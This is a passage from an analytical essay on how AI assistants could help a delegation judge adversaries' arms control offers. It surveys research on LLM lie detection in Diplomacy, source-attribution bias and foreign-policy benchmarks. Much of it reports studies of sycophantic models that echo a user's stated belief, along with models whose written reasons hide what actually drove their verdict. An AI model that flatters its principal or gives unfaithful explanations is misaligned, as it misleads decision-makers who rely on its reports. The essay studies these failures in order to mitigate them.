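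Judging a whole offer as "serious" or not is also too crude. The counterpart might intend to keep its promise of a freeze but not its promise to allow inspections, or its foreign minister might intend to keep both promises when its generals don't intend to keep either. It might also intend to keep a promise only as it understands it, as North Korea may have done in the Leap Day deal. It is therefore better to ask about each promise separately and spell out what keeping it would involve.

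Evidence from a single source is easy to count several times. Suppose a friendly speech, a letter and a newspaper interview each have a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in favor of the offer being serious. Multiplying the three gives about 3.4, which would raise the probability that the offer is serious from 20 percent to 46 percent. But if one press office wrote all three, the second and third add almost nothing, and the right answer is nearer 27 percent. An assistant given all three documents may treat each as separate evidence unless someone tells it where they came from.

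When an assistant reports "43 percent", it may not have calculated anything. It can generate the number the way it generates any other text, with or without evidence. A model that reasons step by step may get the arithmetic right, but it still has to guess the likelihoods used in the calculation. The figure looks more exact than "fairly unlikely", and a principal reading a one-page brief can't see that it could as easily have been 30 or 55. The delegation would learn more by asking how likely a sincere state and a bluffing state would each be to make the offer, with a range and reasons for each estimate. An official who knows the counterpart can dispute "a bluffing state would offer inspections 20 percent of the time" much more easily than "43 percent".

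### Detecting lies in a board game

A delegation could instead ask the assistant directly whether the counterpart is lying. Some evidence on how well that works comes from Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. Players make private deals, then reveal their moves simultaneously, so a player can promise support and attack instead.

*Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used twelve games of Diplomacy whose players had marked which of their own messages contained lies. About 5 percent of the messages did. The researchers drew a test set of 1,000 messages, 80 of them lies, and asked Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, to judge each one. The model received the state of the board, the message, and the moves that CICERO, Meta's Diplomacy-playing program, predicted the sender would make.

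The model called nearly half of the messages deceptive. It caught about 44 of the 80 lies but also raised 412 false alarms over the 920 honest messages. The likelihood ratio of its warning was therefore roughly

(44 / 80) / (412 / 920) ≈ 1.2,

which would raise a 20 percent suspicion of lying to about 23 percent. A stricter version, which flagged a message only when at least half of the promised moves differed from CICERO's prediction, caught fewer than 7 percent of the lies.

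The researchers' own method looks at what each player stands to gain. CICERO can estimate how well a player will do after any combination of moves. Write *R*(*x*, *y*) for the recipient's expected result when the recipient plays *x* and the sender plays *y*, and *S*(*x*, *y*) for the sender's. The sender asks the recipient to play *A* and promises to play *B*. Without the deal the recipient would have played *a*, and the sender's alternative to keeping the promise is *b*. The method calculates three quantities:

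- Bait is *R*(*A*, *B*) − *R*(*a*, *B*), the recipient's gain from going along if the sender keeps the promise.
- Switch is *R*(*A*, *B*) − *R*(*A*, *b*), the recipient's loss if it goes along and the sender breaks the promise.
- Edge is *S*(*A*, *b*) − *S*(*a*, *b*), the sender's gain from having fooled the recipient.

A small classifier then combines these with the wording of the message. It flagged 20 of the 1,000 messages, and 19 of them were lies. It missed the other 61 lies, 41 of which contained no explicit proposal for the method to analyse. On a second, larger collection of games, human reviewers judged about 73 percent of its warnings to be correct.

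The comparison is somewhat unfair to Llama, since the classifier had trained on about 1,800 messages from the same set of games. Current models are also far stronger than Llama 3.1 8B and would probably do better, though it is hard to say by how much. Still, asking about incentives seems a sensible way to judge an arms control offer. In the invented offer, the bait is a western region without new missiles. The switch is the harm to the principal if it holds back its own forces and the counterpart deploys anyway, and the edge is what the counterpart gains from the principal's restraint. Officials can estimate these roughly, but no program can calculate them for real states the way CICERO does for a board game.

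An incentive to cheat is not proof of cheating. The one honest message that the classifier flagged as a lie came from a player who could have gained by betraying a neighbour and didn't. Many of the lies it missed, like diplomatic language, commit the speaker to nothing definite. A phrase such as "ready to consider" would give the method very little to analyse. Players of the game Diplomacy also learn within minutes whether a promise was good, while a state can sincerely keep a missile freeze for three years and then abandon it.

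### How models judge motives

Llama's mistake in the game was to suspect almost everyone. Other models tend to be too charitable when judging people's motives. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, gave models a story about a doctor who learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for treatment that never took place. In some versions the doctor reports the colleague. The models rated possible motives on a six-point scale, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of earlier human participants.

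Four Claude models released in 2026 all rated the doctor who reported the fraud as less self-interested, less keen to harm the colleague and more concerned for others than people did. Gemma 4 12B, a smaller open-weight model from Google, showed the same pattern. In a parallel story where participants answered in their own words, between 8.5 and 16.3 percent of people's answers mentioned a wish to harm or embarrass the colleagues, compared with at most 1 percent of Gemma's. When the researchers added a sentence giving the employee a grudge, between 55 and 93 percent of Gemma's answers mentioned such a wish.

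So the model could recognise malice but seldom suggested it without being given a reason. An assistant that reads an offer on its own may be similarly slow to suggest that the counterpart wants to split the principal from its allies, and quick to suggest it once a cable in the file mentions the idea. If so, its view of the motive depends heavily on which cables the delegation includes. (What the principal's own opinion does to the answer is a related problem, with its own research.)

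This evidence has limits. A rival state with missiles is a much less sympathetic character than a person who reports fraud. The models' charity wasn't general either, since Gemma gave a doctor who kept quiet lower ratings than people did on every motive, good and bad. Nobody knows the true motives of an invented doctor, so the models may have been right and the people too cynical.

### Tests of what models would do

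Most research on language models and foreign policy examines what a state should do rather than what another state means. The best-known early example is a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues, who had models run invented nations in a wargame. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases the game ended in nuclear use. Those models are now several generations old, so the study is mainly of historical interest.

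CSIS and the company Scale AI then built a larger test, the *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025). Specialists wrote 400 short scenarios about using force, intervening abroad, cooperating and forming alliances. Swapping countries into the scenarios produced 66,473 questions, which seven models answered by choosing from two or three options. When the only choice was whether to use force, three models recommended it to the United States and Britain more than half the time, but no model did so for China, India or Russia. In *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision*, CSIS reported a similar difference for all eight models it tested. The models were more alike on cooperation. Each recommended it to all five countries more than 75 percent of the time, though generally less often to Russia, China and India than to the United States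 and Britain.

The benchmark doesn't establish that these models saw Russia and China as peaceful but uncooperative, because the models were advising those countries, not interpreting their behavior. A model that advises Moscow to stay out of an agreement may or may not expect Moscow to break one. The advice and the expectation could well be connected, since both probably draw on the same training text, but the benchmark contains no question about whether a promise is sincere. It also has no correct answers, so it can reveal differences between models but not errors.

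The closest test to arms control is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* by Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), also from CSIS and Scale AI. Of its 151 scenarios, 25 ask whether a state should cooperate with an agreement that limits nuclear weapons or their spread. Eight models answered every version of every question five times, for about 380,000 answers. The table shows results on the arms control questions for the two models that refused to cooperate most often and the two that cooperated most.

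| Model | Declined to cooperate | Questions on which all five answers agreed |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 72% | 77% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69% | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 44% | 63% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 41% | 48% |

A delegation that chose GLM over ERNIE would have got much less cooperative advice. A model's behaviour in a crisis doesn't predict very well how cooperative it will be on arms control. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the least forceful models in the escalation scenarios and never chose to use nuclear weapons, yet it declined arms control more often than five of the other seven models.

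A model might refuse to cooperate because it predicts that the other side would break the agreement, or because it rates the terms as bad even if the other side would comply. It might also be following the local official's opinion included in every arms control question. A count of refusals doesn't distinguish these reasons, just as a count of lawyers who advise against signing a contract doesn't separate those who distrust the other party from those who think the price is too high.

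The multiple-choice format also hides answers that matter for reading offers. The researchers reran a sample of questions with an extra option, "None of the above". On arms control, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 proposed cooperating on certain conditions. Most governments answer a first offer this way, which suggests that a model forced to pick "serious" or "bluff" may also have given a more useful answer if it had another option.

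The benchmark's repeated answers bear most directly on the assistant's 43 percent. Across all eight models, the five answers matched on 65 percent of the arms control questions. Five coin tosses would all match only about 6 percent of the time, so the models were far from random, but on roughly a third of the questions a user who asked once could have got either answer. The order of the options also mattered. On the arms control questions, Llama 4 Maverick picked whichever option came second 65 percent of the time.

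A delegation can deal with some of this by asking several times, changing the order, and reporting how much the answers vary. Five matching answers could still be wrong, because they all come from the same model. In the crisis scenarios, the most consistent model also chose nuclear use most often.

### Who made the offer

Reactive devaluation, the subject of Ross's *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution* (1995), can strongly affect how people judge an arms control proposal. In the 1980s, researchers including the psychologists Constance Stillinger and Lee Ross asked pedestrians in the United States about a plan for drastic nuclear cuts by both superpowers. They told some pedestrians that the plan came from Ronald Reagan, some that it came from unnamed policy analysts, and some that it came from Mikhail Gorbachev.

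| Supposed author | Said the plan was even-handed or favoured the United States |
|---|---|
| Reagan | 90% |
| Policy analysts | 80% |
| Gorbachev | 44% |

The plan was identical each time. Attributing it to Reagan instead of the analysts raised support by only 10 points, whereas attributing it to Gorbachev lowered support by 36, so most of the difference came from distrust of the adversary.

Later work found the same bias outside the Cold War. Israeli participants rated a real Israeli peace proposal lower when they believed Palestinians had written it. Hawkish Israelis also rated a proposal from their own government lower if they thought the government was dovish, so the bias can affect how people judge proposals from their own country.

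The pedestrians were not arms control officials and could not study the details of the plan. They might reasonably have supposed that Gorbachev would not propose cuts that were bad for the Soviet Union. That would justify some caution, but a deal can be good for both sides, and a respondent who assumes otherwise will reject most agreements worth having.

### Models and the author's name

A language model may judge an offer partly by who made it, even though it has no country to defend. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, tested for this bias in four models: OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, xAI's Grok 2 and one from Mistral. The models wrote 4,800 short statements on 24 political and public health topics. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement ten times, once with no description of the author and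 nine times with different descriptions, for a total of 192,000 ratings.

When no author was given, the models mostly agreed with the statements and with each other. When the author was described as "a person from China", agreement fell in all four models. It fell most on statements about international politics, which covered Taiwan, Ukraine and Gaza.

| Model | Fall in agreement on international politics, compared with no named author |
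|---|---|
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 24.4 points |
| Grok 2 | 14.2 points |
| Mistral | 4.5 points (not statistically significant) |
| o3-mini | 2.6 points |

The Chinese model, DeepSeek Reasoner, had the largest drop, so simple hostility to China seems an unlikely cause. The models' explanations suggest that agreement fell when a statement didn't match the views expected of someone from the author's country. DeepSeek's agreement with a statement in favour of Taiwan's independence was 85 percent when the statement was attributed to "a person" and 0 percent when it was attributed to "a person from China", on the grounds that a Chinese person would be expected to support Beijing's position. Similarly, Grok 2's agreement with a statement supporting publicly funded universal healthcare fell from 95 percent for "a person" to 0 percent for "a person from the USA", because the idea didn't match the American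 system. On Gaza, DeepSeek agreed very slightly more when the author was Chinese.

Germani and Spitale think the models associate people with their government's views and rate a statement lower when it doesn't fit those views. This would be a particular problem in arms control, because a conciliatory offer from a hostile government is out of character by definition. The more an offer departed from the counterpart's usual position, the more such a model would mark it down.

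All four of those models are old. No one seems to have published a repeat of the nationality experiment on the models of late 2026, but Loi (2026), in *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, reports a related test that included newer ones. He took six short policy arguments on American AI policy, Germany's limit on government debt and Swiss nuclear energy, and told each model that a particular organisation had made them. Each rating came from a separate conversation. With GPT-6 Sol, an argument based on national security scored 0.36 out of 1 when attributed to CODEPINK, an anti-war group, and 0.64 when attributed to College Republicans. An argument based on civil rights scored 0.74 for CODEPINK and 0.72 for College Republicans.

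If GPT-6 Sol were simply biased against CODEPINK, both arguments should have scored lower. Only the out-of-character one did, which is consistent with what Germani and Spitale found. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 showed similar effects on some of the German and Swiss arguments, while the much older GPT-4o showed only small ones throughout. A newer model is therefore not necessarily safer. But Loi's test always named a source, so it cannot show whether CODEPINK lost points or College Republicans gained them.

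Names and labels affect other kinds of judgement as well. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), fourteen models chose between literary passages, and their preferences shifted by about 26 percentage points when researchers swapped the authorship labels. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that labels changed the scores of identical research proposals, with feasibility scores moving in the opposite direction from the others. A delegation therefore can't correct for the effect by adding a few points to the score of every offer from an adversary.

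The assistant's explanation may not reveal that a proposal's stated source affected its judgment. DeepSeek Reasoner and Grok 2 openly gave the author's nationality as their reason, but *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) describes models whose verdicts changed with the stated source of a text while their written reasons almost never mentioned it. An assistant could write carefully about verification and scope even though the name at the top of the proposal heavily influenced its score. Giving the assistant the same text under a different name is a more direct check and should be one of the tests run before the talks.

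### When the name is evidence

An experienced diplomat may object that it should matter who made the proposal. A government that has broken its last three agreements deserves some suspicion, and an assistant that ignored this would be naive. The Biological Weapons Convention might have turned out better if governments had scrutinized the other signatories more closely.

Loi accepts the objection but argues that models fail to separate three questions: how good an argument is, how credible its source is, and whether the source really made it. In the explanations he examined, doubt about the source's credibility or the attribution often lowered the score for the argument's quality. The same three questions can be separated for an arms control offer, with its terms taking the place of the argument.

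| Question | What the counterpart's identity can properly add |
|---|---|
| What do the terms forbid? | How this government has used the same words before |
| What would they be worth if kept? | Facts about its forces, such as how many missiles it could otherwise deploy |
| Will it keep them? | Its record, its interests and what the offer costs it |
| Is the offer authentic? | Whether the person who delivered it speaks for the government |

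The counterpart's identity matters most for the third question, where it affects both the prior and the likelihoods. For the first two, it supplies particular facts, but a general dislike of the counterpart should not affect the answers. For example, dislike is no reason to read the word "deploy" as covering fewer missiles.

Mixing the questions can change the decision. Suppose the principal values the offer with real inspections at 10 if the counterpart keeps it, and at −4 if the counterpart cheats. At a 43 percent chance of compliance (3/7), it is worth

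(3/7 × 10) − (4/7 × 4) = 2,

so accepting is better than having no deal. Now suppose the assistant, or the principal, also marks the terms down from 10 to 5 because an adversary proposed them. The total falls to about −0.1, and the principal turns down an offer worth taking. The distrust was already in the 43 percent, and the lower value counted it again.

An offer that is out of character remains hard to interpret even after the questions are separated. Loi found that Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes counted an out-of-character position in an argument's favour and sometimes against it. The model raised the score of an argument for loosening Germany's debt limit when it was attributed to Christian Lindner, a politician known for defending the limit, because his change of position suggested that the problem must be severe. It lowered the score of an argument for keeping the limit when it was attributed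 to Saskia Esken, whose party usually favours more public spending, because the position seemed inconsistent.

Either response can be right, depending on whether the change is real and what the adversary sacrifices to make it. A hard-line president who offers inspections on television, over the army's objections, has probably sacrificed something to do so. The same words in an unsigned paper passed along at a reception required no sacrifice, and may not even be the president's. The assistant can look for signs of such sacrifices in the record, such as a general's public complaint or a change in the budget. The delegation should ask it to do so before accepting "this is unlike them" as an argument for or against taking the offer seriously.

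Better terms can also make the judgement less important. The −4 in the example is the harm from cheating that inspectors discover fairly late. If they caught it early enough to cut the harm to 1, the offer would be worth accepting even at the original 20 percent chance of sincerity, since (0.2 × 10) − (0.8 × 1) = 1.2. When the assistant's estimate of sincerity swings between 20 and 60 percent, the delegation may do better to negotiate how much notice inspectors must give than to try to settle the estimate.

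## When the assistant tells its own side what it already believes

A principal who suspects that an offer is a bluff might ask the assistant about it, receive a well-argued memo on why it is a bluff, and become more certain. If the assistant made those arguments because the principal's suspicion was in its input, the memo provides no new evidence about the counterpart. This kind of sycophancy is harder to catch than an invented fact, because every sentence in the memo may be true.

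### How the principal's view reaches the model

The most obvious way officials can lead the assistant to repeat their own belief is to state it in the question, for example by asking the assistant to explain why the offer is a stalling tactic. *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such wording affects a model's answers. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, started with 40 yes-or-no questions on which reasonable people disagree, such as whether couples who share a mother tongue have stronger bonds. They rewrote each question as ten statements that varied in which side they took and how sure they sounded. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered all 440 prompts ten times each, and two of those models graded the answers for flattery, excessive agreement and similar faults.

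Answers to the questions scored close to zero for sycophancy. Plain statements led to more sycophancy, statements with "I believe" to more still, and those with "I am convinced" to the most. Attributing the opinion to "the user" instead of "I" reduced it slightly. The median score was only 1 on a scale of 0 to 15, and the topics were hobbies, relationships and health, so the size of these effects may not carry over to arms control. But an official who is convinced that the counterpart is stalling will naturally write in the style that led to the most sycophancy.

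The view can also appear in the standing instructions that the software sends with every request. A ministry might tell the model that it assists a delegation "facing a counterpart with a long record of bad faith". An official who then types a neutral question still sends the model a slanted prompt, and may not know it.

A side's existing beliefs can also reach the assistant through retrieved memos, a less obvious route and possibly a stronger one. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) took factual questions that four recent models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, had answered correctly, and added a claim supporting a wrong answer. The models changed their answers more often when the claim came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party, and far more often when it came from an apparently credible source, such as an expert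 or a reference work. The output of a lookup tool was especially persuasive. When the user and a more credible source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answers usually adopted the source's.

When a search tool fetches a memo from the ministry's own analysts, the memo looks like a credible source. If the analysts wrote it knowing what the principal thought, the principal's opinion reaches the model with more authority than if the principal had stated it in the question. Five such memos may look like five separate judgements even though they all reflect that one opinion.

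The wording of a search can also slant its results. A search for "signs that the counterpart is stalling" will mostly return passages about stalling. People do the same thing with ordinary search engines when they look up the health risks or benefits of caffeine rather than its effects, and they don't notice that they have narrowed the results.

### Evidence chosen to fit a belief

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show why this can mislead even someone who reasons perfectly. Their user has seen some first evidence *d*₀ and gives each possible explanation *h* a probability *p*(*h* | *d*₀). The user picks one explanation, *h*\*, with a chance equal to its probability, describes it to the assistant and gets back a new piece of evidence, *d*₁. Bayes' rule then gives

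*p*(*h* | *d*₀, *d*₁) ∝ *p*(*d*₁ | *h*) × *p*(*h* | *d*₀).

An honest assistant draws *d*₁ from the world as it really is. Over many rounds, the explanation that best predicts the real evidence pulls ahead of the others, and the user approaches the truth. A sycophantic assistant instead draws *d*₁ from *p*(*d* | *h*\*), the evidence one would expect if the user were right. The user doesn't know this and updates as before. Averaged over the explanations users might bring and the evidence they might get back, the new belief in *h* is

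Σ over *d*₁ of [*p*(*d*₁ | *h*) *p*(*h* | *d*₀) / Σ over *h*′ of *p*(*d*₁ | *h*′) *p*(*h*′ | *d*₀)] × [Σ over *h*\* of *p*(*d*₁ | *h*\*) *p*(*h*\* | *d*₀)].

The last bracket equals the denominator of the first, so the two cancel. That leaves the sum of *p*(*d*₁ | *h*) *p*(*h* | *d*₀) over all possible *d*₁, which is *p*(*h* | *d*₀). So on average, the user ends the conversation with the same belief they started with.

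Individual users' estimates do change, however. Imagine 100 principals who each think there is a 20 percent chance that the counterpart is serious. Twenty of them ask the assistant about a serious counterpart and eighty about a bluffing one. The assistant gives each of them one document chosen to fit the hypothesis they asked about. Suppose a document that fits "serious" is reassuring 75 percent of the time, and one that fits "bluffing" is reassuring 25 percent of the time. Then 35 principals get a reassuring document, which raises their estimate to 43 percent, and 65 get a worrying one, which lowers it to 8 percent. The average is still 20 percent. These numbers would be the same whether or not the real counterpart was serious, because its intentions did not affect which documents the assistant chose. If each principal keeps asking about the same hypothesis, about eighty end up nearly certain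 of a bluff and twenty nearly certain of sincerity.

To test the idea on people, Batista and Griffiths recruited 557 participants for a number puzzle based on a classic experiment from 1960. Each participant saw the sequence 2-4-6, guessed the hidden rule and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. A chatbot running GPT-5.1 then showed them another sequence meant to help, and they guessed again, for three rounds. The rule was that all three numbers are even. Someone who guesses "each number goes up by two" and then sees 8-10-12 will think they were right, but seeing 2-8-14 would show them they were wrong.

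| How the chatbot chose its sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| From a random list, ignoring the guess | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| By default, with no instruction on how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

The default chatbot behaved much like the one told to confirm people's guesses. Its users were about a fifth as likely to find the rule as those who saw random sequences, and slightly more confident at the end than at the start. More people dropped out of the random group than the others, but even if every dropout had failed, roughly a quarter of the random group would still have found the rule.

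The puzzle took about five minutes and nobody had much at stake, so it is weak evidence of how strongly a government would react. Sequences picked without regard to the guess did better than those picked to contradict it, though the study wasn't designed to compare the two. An analyst interpreting an arms control offer could apply this by choosing the sample before asking the model for an interpretation, for example every statement the counterpart has made about these missiles in the past two years.

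### What an echo does to the estimate

In the earlier example, an offer of real inspections had a likelihood ratio of 3, which raised the principal's probability that the offer was serious from 20 percent to 43 percent. Now suppose the principal has told the assistant that the offer is probably a bluff, and the assistant ignores the inspections and returns a memo full of doubts. The principal treats the memo as the independent view of an analyst who is three times as likely to report doubts about a bluffing state as about a serious one. The likelihood ratio is then 1/3, so the odds fall from 0.25 to 0.083, and the probability falls to about 8 percent. If the principal asks again next week and counts the second memo the same way, the probability falls below 3 percent.

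A principal eager for a deal can be just as wrong in the other direction. Suppose the principal starts at 80 percent and the counterpart then refuses any inspection it can't veto, which is evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1/3.

| | Start | After a faithful reading | After one echo instead | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful principal, real inspections offered | 20% | 43% | 8% | under 3% |
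| Eager principal, inspections refused | 80% | 57% | 92% | 97% |

These shifts are large enough to reverse a decision. With the values used before, 10 for an agreement the counterpart keeps and −4 for one it breaks, accepting is worth 2 at 43 percent and about −2.9 at 8 percent. If a broken agreement were worth −20 to the eager principal instead of −4, accepting would be worth about −2.9 at 57 percent but would appear to be worth 7.6 at 92 percent.

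A pure echo should have a likelihood ratio of 1, since the assistant would have written the same memo whatever the counterpart intended. Real assistants are somewhere in between. Suppose one simply agrees with the principal half the time and otherwise gives an honest judgement, reporting doubts about 75 percent of bluffing states and 25 percent of serious ones. When it tells a doubtful principal that the offer looks like a bluff, the ratio is

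(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25) / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.75) = 0.625 / 0.875 ≈ 0.71,

which should lower 20 percent to only about 15. When it disagrees and reports that the offer looks serious, flattery can't be the reason, so the ratio is still the full 3. A principal who knows the assistant leans their way should therefore pay much more attention when it disagrees.

This correction requires the principal to know roughly how sycophantic the assistant is. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated long conversations and found that even an ideal reasoner could become dangerously confident in a false belief. This still happened when the chatbot stated no falsehoods, and when the user knew it might be sycophantic. It is probably much more useful for the principal to know how often the assistant flatters than to know only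 that it may.

### When the user knows something

An assistant that ignored everything its user believed would also be a poor one. If the official has spent the morning with the counterpart's deputy minister, "I think they mean it" is real evidence. A test that only adds the user's opinion and checks whether the answer changes can't distinguish an assistant that is flattering the user from one that is learning from them.

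Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, deal with this by asking for the same probability in three ways. One prompt has only the evidence, another adds that a named third person believes the outcome will happen, and the last replaces that person's name with "I". Any reasonable adviser might move somewhat on hearing another person's opinion. The extra movement when that person turns out to be the user is the part they call sycophancy, and they measure it as a change in log odds:

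log [*P*(user) / (1 − *P*(user))] − log [*P*(third person) / (1 − *P*(third person))].

One task was to forecast how unfinished conversations, including negotiations, would end, and the other two were to judge whether actions were moral or culturally acceptable. Across the three tasks, a third person's opinion moved GPT-4o mini's answers by 0.323, and presenting the opinion as the user's own added only 0.075. Without the third-person comparison, the whole shift would have looked like sycophancy, although about four-fifths of it occurred regardless of whose opinion it was. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, hardly moved for a third person's opinion but moved by 1.163 for the user's. If these figures are log-odds using natural logarithms, a shift of 1.163 would turn 20 percent into 44, while GPT-4o mini's extra 0.075 would turn it into 21. Claude Haiku 4.5, the newest model tested, moved an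 extra 0.069 when the opinion was the user's.

These prompts identified the third person only by a common first name. A principal who reads intelligence reports may know more than "Anna", so some extra movement could be justified. The method works best when both speakers would have the same information.

BASIL also compares each answer with the one Bayes' rule would give from the model's own stated prior and likelihoods. The user's opinion usually increased the error when the model had already changed its estimate too much in response to the evidence, but tended to reduce it, by accident, when the model had changed its estimate too little. With GPT-4o mini, the error rose by 0.097 in the first case and fell by 0.104 in the second, so the overall average barely changed. A ministry that looked only at average error might conclude that the officials' opinions did no harm.

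More troubling, Shapira and colleagues found that a model that defers less to the user may also learn less from credible sources. They included questions that the models had got wrong, where changing the answer would have been an improvement. On these, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21 percent of the time and a credible source's suggestion 27 percent of the time, against 78 and 98 percent for Claude Sonnet 5. Opus would look like the better adviser if judged only on its resistance to the user. The more that instructions against sycophancy reduced deference to the user, the more they tended to reduce the influence of good sources too.

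Part of the reason seems to be in the models themselves. In two small open-weight models, the researchers set to zero 1,000 weights, out of billions, that supported sycophancy. The models then deferred less to users and did about as well as before on reading, facts and coding, but they also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources. In another experiment, the four larger models behaved much the same whether they were told that the user or only a private grader would see the answer. Training that rewards agreeable answers may well contribute to sycophancy, but this suggests that the models also rely too much on whatever text they are given.

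An assistant that resists the principal's opinion is useful to a delegation only if it still revises its interpretation when a new cable shows that the counterpart has moved its launchers. The published evidence comes from multiple-choice questions about facts, and no one seems to have used diplomatic documents to test the trade-off between resisting opinion and responding to new information.

### Flattering advice that still helped

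The strongest evidence on the other side comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). The 1,510 American participants each faced ten decisions from a set of 30 that economists commonly study, such as how much to invest, how much to share with a stranger and what to guess another player will do. They first indicated which way they were leaning, then either decided alone or talked to a chatbot for about three minutes. The chatbot ran GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, with instructions that either imitated an ordinary consumer product or added encouragement to support the user.

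The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic, and 62 percent of the considerations it raised favoured the participant's leaning. Yet the gap between participants leaning in opposite directions shrank by 0.22 standard deviations, from a little over 1, when it should have grown if they had taken those considerations at face value. Answers also became more accurate where a correct one existed. In a survey of 249 researchers, 82 percent had predicted that the gap would grow.

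Greater sycophancy weakened the effect. With the more supportive chatbot, 77 percent of the considerations favoured the user, and the gap no longer differed significantly from the gap among people who had decided alone. Conlon and Schwardmann think people learned from the facts and counterarguments and allowed for a slant they expected. People who used AI at least weekly moved more towards the middle than people who used it less, which fits that explanation.

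This result can be reconciled with the one from the number puzzle. The puzzle's default chatbot chose the evidence and offered almost nothing against the user's guess, whereas in the economic decisions more than a third of the chatbot's considerations went against the user, and people could weigh them.

Conlon and Schwardmann also sent their opening messages to 102 other models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. All of them gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and this imbalance had shown no significant trend since 2024. So sycophancy is still normal in recent models, at about the level that did no harm in this experiment. The results for Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 suggest that two models from the same company can still respond very differently when a user asserts a fact.

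### Whether a leader would respond the same way

An analyst who types their own questions is in roughly the same position as Conlon and Schwardmann's participants. The effect was about as large in tasks that involved predicting other people as in those that didn't, which is encouraging for anyone trying to understand a counterpart.

The participants had typed their own messages and could allow for the chatbot's tendency to agree with them. A leader, however, usually reads a one-page brief and has no way of knowing that an aide typed "the minister thinks this is a stall" before asking for an analysis. The chatbot's echo of that view then reaches the leader under the aide's name and looks like independent support. Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation depends on readers expecting the slant, so it offers little reassurance about leaders.

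The participants also had nothing to defend, since they had chosen their leaning in private a minute earlier. A leader who has said on television that the offer is a trick would suffer politically for changing position. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may do more harm where people's identities are involved, and evidence from personal quarrels suggests the same. A study in *Science* led by Cheng (2026) found that models endorsed people's actions 49 percent more often than other humans did. Participants who discussed a real conflict with a sycophantic model became surer that they were right. According to a summary from Stanford University (2026), they still preferred the agreeable AI, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann's participants slightly disliked the extra flattery. The quarrel experiments compared the sycophantic model with a less agreeable AI rather than with no AI, so they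 don't show that people would have done better alone. Still, a dispute with an adversary state seems closer to a quarrel than to an investment decision.

People changed their views more when the chatbot stated more objective facts, and an assistant in arms control talks may also have fewer of these to offer. Many of the useful facts are classified, and without access to them the assistant can offer mostly arguments.

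Staff could make up for some of this. If half the delegation leans towards the offer and half against it, each half may get flattering advice that still contains some of the other side's best points, and the two may end up closer together. That depends on the delegation having two sides. If everyone already shares the leader's view, the assistant will probably give them all much the same memo. (Whether the leader listens to a dissenting adviser is a separate problem.)

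There is less research on sycophancy in government and military use than in consumer use. Kwik (2025), in *Digital Yes-Men*, argues that sycophancy in AI systems that help armed forces choose targets and plan operations would worsen commanders' existing biases in the short term and lead whole organisations to trust the systems too much in the long term. A summary by the Asser Institute, where he works (*Digital yes-men*, 2025), gives the example of an officer who is told that a target is clear of civilians when a family has just taken shelter there. Kwik's argument is theoretical, and he doesn't measure how often this happens. His concern about long-term trust may apply even more to arms control. An army may discover within hours that a target was not clear, but a government that has rejected an offer as a bluff on an assistant's advice may go on trusting that assistant.

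### Keeping the view out of the question

The simplest remedy, telling the model not to be sycophantic, doesn't work very well. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests in which a model judged between the user and another party. Asking GPT-4.1 to ignore which party was the user reduced its bias only slightly, and telling it not to be sycophantic turned it against the user. In arms control talks, an assistant that overcorrected like this might defend the adversary's offer because the principal doubted it, which would be no more informative than agreeing with the principal.

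Dubois and colleagues had more success changing the input. On their statistical scale, where higher means more sycophantic, answers to statements averaged 1.13. Instructing the model to answer without sycophancy lowered the average to 0.51. Having the model rewrite the statement as a question before answering lowered it to 0.16. When one model rewrote the statement and passed only the question to another, the average fell to −0.55. This last method probably works best because the answering model never receives the opinion.

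A question can still reveal what the user believes. Batista and Griffiths note that if a question ends with "or is it just me?", a chatbot is likely to agree whether the user asks if films are getting longer or if they are getting shorter. "Is this a stalling tactic?" is better than "This is a stalling tactic", but it is better still to ask side by side how likely a serious government and a bluffing one would be to make the proposal, as when estimating a likelihood ratio.

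Rewording the question doesn't remove an opinion contained in the assistant's standing instructions or the ministry's memos. The delegation has to remove opinions from the instructions itself. To keep the memos from influencing the assistant's first reading, it can ask for an interpretation based only on the offer and the counterpart's own past statements, save that answer, and then show the assistant the ministry's analysis.

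Developers can also train models to resist pressure. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, had a model answer the same true-or-false question many times, each time also predicting how its other answers would be split. The main part of the reward for an answer is

log (share of responses giving that answer / share the responses predicted),

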